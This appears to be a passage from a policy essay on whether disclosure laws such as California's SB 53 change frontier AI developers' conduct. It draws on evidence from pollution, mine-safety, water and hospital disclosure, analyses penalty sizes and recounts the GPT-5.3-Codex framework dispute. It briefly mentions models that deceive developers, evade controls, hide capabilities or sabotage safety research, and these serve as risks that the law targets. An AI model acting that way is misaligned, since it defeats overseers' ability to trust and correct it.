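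*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of what readers can learn. It models a sender who investigates in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport. The audience is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, but it learns nothing from a test the sender chose not to run.

### The harm falls on outsiders

Readers must also care about what they learn, and the action cycle looks weakest at this step for catastrophic risk. In Polinsky and Shavell's model without liability, a consumer buys a product if its value to them is at least the price plus the harm they expect to suffer from it. News of greater harm therefore reduces sales. But most victims of a bioweapon made with a model's help would never have bought anything from the developer. Buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model consider only harm to themselves, so the news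 may leave sales unchanged.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being used in an attack that kills 10,000 of the world's eight billion people at random. The expected toll is ten deaths, but the added risk to any one user is about one in 800 million. Unlike a diner who avoids food poisoning by staying away from a dirty restaurant, a user who cancels a subscription barely reduces their own risk, because the attacker can still use the model.

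Investors have more at stake than customers, but they can't lose more than they invested. If a model causes $200 billion of damage and its developer is worth $50 billion, three quarters of the loss falls on other people, even if every victim wins in court. Fung and colleagues observed the same problem with pollution. A company may cut its emissions to protect its reputation, but it has little reason to react when neighbours move away, because that is unlikely to affect its profits.

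Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), who generally support disclosure, advise governments in *Targeting Transparency* to use other policies if no agreed measurements exist or if officials cannot communicate the risk clearly. They suggest a ban may be better where people's varied responses to disclosure would leave the public exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. Frontier AI arguably raises both kinds of problem.

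Disclosure could change a developer's conduct partly because buyers' and outsiders' interests overlap. For example, a model that deceives its developer may also deceive a customer. More importantly, some people who react to disclosures can act on outsiders' behalf or hold the developer accountable for harming them.

Legislators answer to voters, including those who have never used the model. A framework with an alarmingly high threshold gives legislators something specific to legislate on. But passing a law is slow, and the prospect of a stricter one worries a developer only if it might take effect. The loss of the bans in California and New York makes that harder to believe.

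Courts can make a developer bear part of the loss. If victims can recover damages, the developer's investors and insurers have a reason to study its safety documents. Polinsky and Shavell show that when firms must pay for all harm to consumers, however careful they were, they build the risk into their prices. The same reasoning should apply to harm to people who aren't customers, up to the limit of what the company can pay. But courts usually award damages after the harm has happened, which is a serious weakness when the harm is mass death.

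Staff can act sooner, since they may learn of a bad result before release and object while managers are still deciding. Some presumably took their jobs because they worry about these risks. But a delay could hurt their salaries, and perhaps the value of their shares, so it is hard to predict how willing they would be to speak up.

The objection therefore seems largely right about customers but only partly right about investors. It is weaker for disclosures that reach staff, legislators and courts, but these readers need to know which tests the company ran, what failed and who decided to go ahead.

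### The California Report and transparency washing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by Governor Newsom's expert group, argues for informing the public and its representatives. It calls its approach "trust but verify" and takes no position on any particular bill. It starts from the fact that companies know things about their products that others do not. Tobacco companies publicly stressed the uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was, and the energy industry documented the possible consequences of climate change internally. The report does not claim that AI companies have the same motives, and it notes that many have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

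Besides publication, they recommended whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, legal safe harbours for the evaluators, and a system for reporting harms after release so that existing regulators could act on them.

Bommasani and colleagues also argued that courts tend to fill the gap when no specific law exists. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted him under a general computer-crime statute, but the security weaknesses remained. The case supports their claim that a technology can be subject to oversight without a dedicated law, but it also suggests that punishing one person afterward does little to make a technology safer.

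A disclosure rule can also help to prevent stronger regulation, as one did with tobacco. The first regulation of the industry, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for this in place of a stronger warning, and the weaker federal regulation overrode more assertive efforts by the states.

Critics of technology companies make a related charge of transparency washing, in which a company publishes enough to appear accountable and so faces less pressure to change. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Monika Zalnieriute's argument that this serves major technology companies by creating an illusion of substantive change. It also cites Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people find the flood of compulsory information neither comprehensible nor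 useful.

Shen and colleagues examined laws on AI training data and found that the required disclosures often do not serve the laws' stated goals, that nobody reliably checks them, and that they may not change what developers do. Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, co-wrote the study, so this criticism does not come from opponents of transparency. Older disclosure policies had similar problems. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil examined eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant to help.

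Some of the same criticism applies to SB 53, because its basic transparency report contains so little about danger. The summaries of risk assessments are more useful, but a developer may focus on the dangers it reports and neglect others. Weil and colleagues describe this problem in hospitals, where a duty to disclose some aspects of patient safety can increase the risks hospitals do not have to report.

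Readers can check a document for transparency washing by asking whether a bad test result would have changed it. If a company sets a measurable threshold in advance and later reports its model's result beside that threshold, the report would have looked different had the model failed. But a company could publish a statement that it takes biological risk seriously whatever its tests had found.

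## What has disclosure without a veto achieved in other fields?

In several industries, companies behaved better after a law made them publish figures on the harm they caused. In the best studies, the improvement ranges from about 6% to more than 40%. Most of these companies also answered to a regulator with its own powers, so the evidence shows more about what disclosure adds to regulation than about what it achieves alone. Researchers have found little sign that companies changed their conduct when they only had to describe their policies.

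A simple before-and-after comparison can't settle whether a disclosure law worked, because companies may have been improving anyway. Stronger studies compare the improvement at companies the law covered with the improvement at companies it didn't.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year but does not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory.

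Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke count the US Toxics Release Inventory as a success because releases of listed chemicals fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. They argue that the EPA's main role was to supply information that citizens, campaigners and companies could act on.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied how investors reacted to the first release of Toxics Release Inventory data, in June 1989. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, relative to what the movement of the whole market would have predicted. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* notes that early research on the inventory consisted mainly of such share-price studies, which measure investors' reactions rather than pollution.

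Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on news of their emissions later cut those emissions more than others in their industries. That fits the idea that companies respond when readers of their disclosures punish them. But a company with surprisingly high emissions may also have had more waste that it could eliminate cheaply, whatever its shareholders thought.

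*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) reports that other researchers found disclosure had little or no effect. One study it cites, by Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), found that companies that lost market value released less waste on site but sent more elsewhere, so the total barely changed.

The inventory's effect is hard to isolate because the law covered large manufacturers across the whole country at once, which left no good comparison group. Plants may also have cut releases to comply with other laws, such as the Clean Air Act. Bui and Kapon calculate that chemicals regulated under that act make up about half of all reported releases by weight.

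Some of the reported decline may also not be real. Plants estimate their own releases and don't have to report chemicals they use in amounts below a set threshold. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to study how such thresholds distort the public record. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases drop to zero even though its actual releases have hardly changed. A developer could similarly keep a training run just under a threshold of 10^26 operations.

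Researchers also disagree about whether neighbours used the figures. Earlier work found that the inventory did not influence households, but Sanders found that when it expanded in 1998, median house prices fell by 2–3% in the affected areas. Homebuyers had figures for specific plants and could choose to live elsewhere, but nobody can avoid a frontier model's risks by moving.

### Factories that wrote their own plans

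The closest match to an AI safety framework is a type of law, adopted by fourteen American states in the early 1990s, that required factories to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts required managers to study their operations and look for alternatives, but not to carry out the resulting plan. The legislature set no emissions limits and did not require particular equipment, as Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

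Scholars call this management-based regulation. The state requires a company to plan for a risk but lets the company choose the target and the method. SB 53 takes the same approach to catastrophic risk, except that a large developer must also follow the framework it writes.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants and compared changes at those under the planning laws with changes at those elsewhere. The plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more and were more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing the production process to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, reporting on her research at a Harvard conference, put the reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds more than at similar plants.

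This is the best evidence that a law can improve safety by making companies write their own plans. But the outcome was measured by total weight, so a pound of a mild solvent counted as much as a pound of mercury, and a few very large plants could have accounted for much of the average.

Speir read Bennear's research differently. In a review of *Leveraging the Private Sector*, which includes an earlier chapter by her on the same laws, he noted that the planning states had lower releases before the laws took effect. He concluded that this undermined any claim that the laws caused the decline.

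A lower starting point does not by itself invalidate the finding, because Bennear's 2007 study compared changes rather than final figures. Suppose the average plant in planning states went from 80 tonnes to 50, while the average plant elsewhere went from 120 to 100. Comparing only the final figures would credit the laws with the whole 50-tonne gap, although 40 tonnes of it existed beforehand. Comparing the changes credits them with 10 tonnes. But Speir's point does leave a reasonable doubt, since states that were already cleaner may have been improving faster for other reasons, such as stricter inspectors.

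A plan to cut pollution can reduce it even when nobody has to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Nash suggest that managers often do not know where polluting less would save money, and would rather not spend time finding out. Once a law makes them look, they have good reason to adopt the changes that pay for themselves. Bennear also showed in theory that planning laws could work by letting companies and regulators share what they know.

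Some AI safety measures may pay for themselves too. A developer that protects its model weights from theft also protects its most valuable trade secret, and one that stops its agents from exceeding their instructions has a better product to sell. But a careful risk assessment could lead a developer to conclude that it should delay a model worth billions of dollars. Many participants at the Harvard conference thought that the largest environmental gains needed heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning requirements alone would achieve them. The factory evidence is therefore strongest as support for the idea that SB 53 will lead developers to take cheap precautions.

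Researchers could also check plans made under the factory laws against each plant's yearly releases, which it had to report to the national inventory whatever its plan contained. SB 53 produces no comparable yearly figure for catastrophic risk.

#### Evidence from related programmes

Bui and Kapon examined a broader set of state pollution-prevention programmes, using 16 years of data on nearly 6,500 plants. Some programmes offered technical advice, seminars, grants or awards, and some charged filing fees or penalised failure to report. None legally required a plant to pollute less, but on average they reduced a plant's yearly releases by 11–15%.

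Industrial plants changed their releases in response to filing fees and penalties for not reporting, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. This suggests that a penalty for bad reporting does little when officials can't tell whether a report is accurate. Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional rules did not already cover.

Bui and Kapon also found that better practices spread through industries, including to plants in states without such programmes. Published safety frameworks could spread practices in the same way, since a developer can copy a rival's method for testing a dangerous capability. If developers outside a disclosure law did this, a study comparing them with developers under the law would underestimate the law's effect.

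A study can easily overstate a programme's effect by counting improvements that came before it. About 300 metal finishers joined the EPA's voluntary Strategic Goals Program, launched in 1998, and showed large improvements since 1992. But Coglianese and Nash report Jason Scott Johnston's finding that many of those improvements came before the programme began. A study of SB 53 could easily make the same mistake, because much of the law codified existing practice.

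Rules on chemical accidents deal with a danger more like AI's. Since the 1990s, the EPA has required plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to assess what could go wrong, plan for it, describe a worst-case release and report their accidents. According to Speir's review, the effect on safety is still an open question. In 1999, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case scenarios because officials feared terrorists would use them.

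Researchers did learn from the accident reports. Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents across more than 15,000 plants and found that more hazardous plants had more accidents, as did plants whose parent companies carried more debt relative to equity. He had enough cases to analyse because chemical plants have many small accidents for each disaster. Researchers will have far fewer cases to study under SB 53.

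Managers' attitudes matter as well. Robert Kagan sorted the managers of 14 pulp mills by their attitude to the environment before he looked at the mills' pollution. According to Speir, mills whose managers were "true believers" had a quarter to a third of the water pollution of mills run by "reluctant compliers". Yet the industry's largest gains over time came when governments tightened their standards. A required framework may help a committed AI developer become safer, but a reluctant developer may fill in the headings without changing its practices.

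Coglianese and Nash recommend that governments seriously consider planning requirements but not rely mainly on them for environmental protection. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, by Bennear and Coglianese, likewise finds that flexible rules sometimes work, and questions whether their marginal gains justify wider use. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Coglianese and David Lazer, argues that planning rules suit industries in which companies differ widely and regulators struggle to measure results. In any field, those same features make it hard to tell whether the plans have done any good.

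### Mines, tap water and stolen data

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress required mining companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already on a government website, but the new rule put them where investors would see them.

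*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies, which had to include mine-safety records in their financial reports, with other American mines. The disclosure rule reduced injuries by 13% and citations for safety violations by 11%. It also reduced labour productivity by about 0.9%, which suggests that companies gave up some productivity to make their mines safer.

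Federal inspectors can fine a mine's owner and order miners out of a dangerous area. They had these powers over both groups of mines, so the powers alone do not explain why one group improved more. But the inspectors also produced the records that investors read, so a company could not make its record look better simply by describing its safety policy in more reassuring terms. The Upper Big Branch disaster may also have worried listed companies more than private ones, because a listed company owned the mine.

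Disclosure had a larger effect on drinking water. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to send their customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could often use less conspicuous methods. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger suppliers required to mail reports reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

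Hardly any of these customers could switch to another water company. Local officials may have feared angry voters, or managers may simply have disliked telling their customers about a violation. The result is encouraging for AI disclosure because it shows that disclosure can work even when readers can't switch suppliers. But federal law already defined a violation and required suppliers to test for it, and regulators could enforce the standards.

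Companies can influence their results even on a clearly defined test. *Sampling Out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) found that some Massachusetts water suppliers took extra bacterial samples in a way that helped them avoid violations. An AI developer has much more freedom because it chooses both the test and the number of attempts.

Data-breach laws require a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected, but they don't let officials approve its security in advance. California's law took effect in 2003 and most other states followed at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states with and without a law in the same years. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, the paper estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of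 6.1%.

A company that must notify a million customers of a breach has a direct reason to prevent one. The customers can also protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit files. Both responses could reduce identity theft, and the overall figure combines their effects. Only the company's response has a close counterpart in SB 53. The state keeps reports of AI incidents confidential, so people at risk may not learn of an incident in time to take precautions, even if useful ones exist.

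### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the favourite example of disclosure that works. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

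Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. The fuller data did not support the finding that the cards reduced illness. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. As a placebo test, they looked at other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent improvement.

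The 2019 study removes the best evidence that restaurant grades prevented illness, though it does not prove that grades are useless. It should also make people cautious about rising scores, because restaurants may learn what inspectors check, or inspectors may hesitate to give a bad grade that everyone will see. Researchers cannot show that fewer people fell ill, even though diners saw a simple grade at the door when choosing where to eat and health inspectors could close a dangerous kitchen.

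Surgeons' report cards apparently made some patients worse off. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass surgery, by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Supporters could cite *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994), which reported a 41% fall in risk-adjusted deaths between 1989 and 1992.

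That figure covers only patients who had the operation. A surgeon who worries about a published death rate can lower it by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. Statistical adjustment will not fully prevent this if the surgeon can see signs of danger that are missing from the data.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used Medicare records to compare elderly heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards on cardiac surgery, with those in other states. They included patients whether or not they had surgery. The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but surgeons also selected healthier patients. Overall, the policy led to more spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients, at least in the short run.

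AI developers can similarly improve their published results without reducing the danger. They could leave out a test that the model might fail, or test it with weak tools and then release it with better ones. They could also use a troubling model only internally. The risk that they will do so is greatest when readers care about a single score, though a vague report without any scores is not much better.

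### Statements about slavery and the environment

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a yearly turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement on slavery in their business and supply chains. The statement must describe the steps the company has taken or say that it has taken none, so a company can comply while doing nothing about slavery. The home secretary can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but the law sets no fine for failing to publish one.

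A 2019 independent review of the Modern Slavery Act by the politicians Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reported an estimate that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, found in *Modern Slavery Act: Five Years of Reporting* (2021) that the government had not obtained a single injunction. There is no good estimate of how much forced labour the law prevented, because nobody has a reliable yearly count. Employers hide forced labour, often several suppliers away from the company that publishes the statement.

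SB 53 is stricter because it imposes penalties, and it covers so few companies that a missing document would be obvious. But section 54 is a warning about documents that describe a process. A company can truthfully write that it has trained its buyers and questioned its suppliers without knowing whether any worker is free to leave.

Environmental impact statements show how much a procedure can achieve when courts enforce it. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a dam or a road, before taking them. The duty falls on the government, but it also affects private companies whose projects need federal approval.

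*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a company's plan to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. Opponents argued that the National Environmental Policy Act required the Forest Service to produce a complete plan to protect air quality and mule deer, and a worst-case analysis of the effects on the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency may go ahead with a harmful action if it has properly studied the harm.

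In 1986, the government replaced its requirement for a worst-case analysis with a narrower rule. Agencies still had to consider catastrophic effects, even unlikely ones, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. This sensibly excluded wild speculation, but it also made new kinds of danger easy to leave out, because the evidence for them might not exist yet. A similar rule for AI could have the same problem.

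Environmental impact statements have had more force than Stevens's sentence suggests. A court can set aside an approval until the agency repairs its analysis, and a long delay may kill a project. *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen 2002) described how agencies add protective measures to a project to keep its effects below the level that requires a full statement. The burden of disclosure itself then encourages safer conduct. The threat of delay has weakened since *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies.

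Unlike the environmental statute, the state AI laws carry no threat of delay, although they do require a developer to follow its own plan. It is hard to judge how much cleaner the environmental statute made the country, because it applied to every federal agency from the start, leaving none for comparison.

### Does anyone read disclosures?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers should largely give up on mandated disclosure because it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. People facing a mortgage contract or a medical consent form usually have neither the expertise nor the patience to do this.

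Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosures crowd each other out. A single notice may take only five minutes to read, but a person who read every privacy policy, warranty and loan document would have time for little else, so ignoring disclosures is often sensible. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms will solve this, because the decisions themselves are complicated.

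Their explanation of why lawmakers keep passing such laws may be the part most relevant to AI. Disclosure costs the government little, appeals to both left and right, and lets politicians respond to a scandal without forbidding anything. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 fits this explanation fairly well, although the expert group behind the later law gave serious reasons for it.

The critique is weaker where disclosure can work without ordinary people reading it. Few people in Massachusetts probably read their water report closely, yet suppliers committed fewer violations. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, concluded that disclosure often changes the behaviour of the companies that disclose more than that of consumers. Safety frameworks also have readers other than customers, so they may have an effect even if the public ignores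 them.

### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the cases. "Authority" means any public body that had relevant powers, including powers under other laws.

| Disclosure | Measured result | Authority behind it | Could people count the harm? | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Share prices fell; effect on releases disputed | EPA; clean-air rules covered about half of releases | Yes, from companies' estimates | Investors, neighbours, campaigners |
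| Factories' pollution plans | Nearly 60,000 pounds more reduction than at similar plants | State environmental agencies | Yes, through the inventory | Managers |
| Chemical-accident plans | Effect uncertain | EPA | Small accidents, but rarely disasters | Regulators, neighbours |
| Mine-safety records | Injuries down 13% | Inspectors who can clear a mine | Yes | Investors |
| Drinking-water reports | Violations down 30–44% | State and federal water regulators | Yes | Residents, local officials |
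| Data-breach notices | Related identity theft down 6.1% | Mainly state attorneys general | Partly, from complaints | Affected customers |
| Restaurant grades | Claimed 20% fall in illness did not hold up | Inspectors who can close a restaurant | Partly | Diners |
| Surgeons' report cards | Worse health among sicker patients | State health departments | Yes, but adjustment was imperfect | Patients, doctors |
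| Slavery statements | No reliable estimate | Home secretary, through a court | No | Investors, campaigners |
| Environmental impact statements | No clear comparison group | Courts that can set aside an approval | Mostly forecasts | Citizens who sue |

An authority was present in the weak cases as well as the strong ones, so having one is not enough to make disclosure effective. Authorities often helped most by defining and checking what companies reported. Mine inspectors wrote the citations that investors later read, and federal standards determined what water suppliers had to disclose. The home secretary's unused power to seek an injunction did not serve this purpose for slavery statements.

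The clearest successes involved harms that were frequent enough to count. AI catastrophes are, almost by definition, too rare for that. Suppose frontier models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a disclosure law halves that chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the law worked, even if it had halved the expected deaths.

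Readers could use a substitute measure, as they do with chemical accidents, such as the number of times a model evades its controls in a standard test or the number of successful attempts to steal its weights. But the measure has to predict disasters, and researchers have no past AI catastrophes to check it against. It also has to mean the same thing at each company, and without common tests and thresholds, one developer may rate a risk "low" that another would rate "medium".

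Companies also improved more readily when fixing the problem was cheap or when the reaction to disclosure was expensive for them. A factory might save money by wasting fewer chemicals, and a mine owner might fear its shareholders. Few readers of a frontier developer's disclosures lose money as directly as the shareholders of a dangerous mine. Developers seem to have a stronger incentive to prevent security lapses, which embarrass them and may harm their customers, than to hold back a popular model because of a small chance of mass death.

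If frontier AI follows the pattern of these industries, disclosure should most affect precautions that are fairly cheap and easy to check, such as running a promised test, securing model weights and reporting an incident on time. A company's choice of how much catastrophic risk to accept is expensive to change and hard for outsiders to measure, and none of these studies gives much reason to expect that publication alone would change that choice.

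## What do the penalties and self-written frameworks bind a developer to?

SB 53 binds a large frontier developer mainly to the promises in its own safety framework, which it may rewrite. This duty therefore restrains a developer only if its promises are specific and it would lose more by breaking or withdrawing them than by keeping them.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Before 2026, a company that skipped a promised safety test risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. California law now lets the attorney general seek a penalty for the skipped test itself, without showing that anyone relied on the promise or was harmed, or that the model was dangerous.

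How much a framework binds a developer depends on its wording. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model that helps novices complete more than 20% of the steps in making a certain pathogen. Another writes that it will assess biological risk and apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. Both satisfy the act, which only requires them to describe how they "approach" the subject. If each then releases a model that helps novices complete 30% of the steps, the first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the two models are equally dangerous.

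A developer can also withdraw a promise without anyone's consent. The new version of its framework may be weaker than the old one, and the act sets no standard for the justification the developer must publish for a material change. The developer apparently has 30 days from the change to publish that justification, so it might drop a test, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

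That would carry some risk. The transparency report due at release has to summarise the assessments made under the framework, so readers might notice a missing test. Leaving the old promise on the website could count as a misleading statement. A company that produced its revised framework only after someone spotted the breach would have to persuade a court that the revision came first.

The good-faith defence applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, and it doesn't cover claims that are honest but careless. The text offers no such defence to a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework and omits a required safeguard, although a court could treat the mistake as less severe and set a smaller penalty.

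Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that spots a breach can complain to him but cannot sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's new oversight office will have broad power to make rules and can add reporting or publication requirements. The office might use that power to demand more specific frameworks without a new statute, but it is less clear that it could tell a developer where to set a safety threshold.

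### What legislators cut from SB 53

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025 lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. Several of them weakened enforcement:

- They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a scale that had set different penalties for different violations.
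- They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They added the good-faith defence for statements.
- They took whistleblower protection away from contractors, including outside auditors and the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- They let developers send the state a confidential summary of the risks of internal use, where an earlier version had required publication.

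Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

These cuts reinforce each other because the attorney general is less likely to learn of a violation and can seek only a smaller penalty when he does. No auditor will look for violations, and contractors who know of one have less protection if they report it.

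The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that a $1 million penalty was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Legislators did not grant the grace period. It makes sense for a missing contact address, but it would also have let a developer release a model without a promised test and run the test two months later.

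### Whether $1 million deters anyone

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If *F* is the fine, *p* the chance of having to pay it and *G* the gain, the condition is:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a promised test would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $20 million in sales. If skipping the test carries a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $500,000. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to deter the developer. Even if the developer were certain to pay the $1 million, skipping the test would leave it $19 million better off.

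The same penalty works much better when compliance costs little. If filing a report late saves a developer $50,000 in staff time, doing so loses money on average once the chance of paying the full fine exceeds 5%. SB 53 should therefore have the most effect on inexpensive precautions, as in the industries researchers have studied, but it gives a developer little financial reason to delay a profitable model.

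In August 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At $40 billion, a company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The table compares the maximum penalties for a company of that size. SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, would have capped fines at 10% of a model's training cost, or 30% for a repeat offence, so its row is based on a model that took $1 billion of computing to train.

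| Rule | Maximum penalty | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| SB 53 before the cuts | $10 million | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
| SB 1047 | $100 million, then $300 million | 22 hours, then 66 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion | 11 days |

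A fine that is small relative to a company's revenue can still deter a violation if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it gains from the violation. With a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, a developer that stands to gain $20 million would lose money on average if it had more than a 1.7% chance of paying in full. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of being fined would have to be higher than that to deter the developer. The European fine also applies to duties set by the AI Act, such as mitigating systemic risk, so a company cannot avoid it just by promising less.

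The California penalty could add up because it applies per violation, but the legislature did not define what counts as one violation. If a developer released three models and left out four promised risk ratings each time, the attorney general might count three violations or twelve. Even a $12 million penalty would be less than the $20 million gain in the example.

Besides the fine, a company that commits a violation may have to pay lawyers, hand over internal documents and explain itself to customers. Other laws may also provide stronger remedies. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That remedy would take away the gain regardless of how large a fine the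 law allows. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties, but only $2,500 per violation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was accused of breaking its own framework less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets OpenAI's risk levels and safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was taking a precautionary approach.

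OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to prevent a model with high cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI released such a model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's denial that it broke the law.

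OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

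The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, so the company could not rule out the ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project itself, that former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed.

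A court would have to decide what the framework meant on the day of the release. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat a framework the same way. But they might also hesitate to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. The good-faith defence would not apply, because this allegation concerns missing safeguards rather than a misleading statement.

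The way OpenAI clarified its promise is more worrying than the original ambiguity. A developer that can settle what a promise means in the same report that announces the release is hardly bound by it, because it can choose the meaning after seeing the test results. If OpenAI had published the narrower reading beforehand, the duty to justify material changes would have given the public reason to expect an explanation.

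Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No publicly reported penalty or ruling has resolved the dispute, so developers don't yet know how a court would interpret a framework or whether the state will act on a complaint like this.

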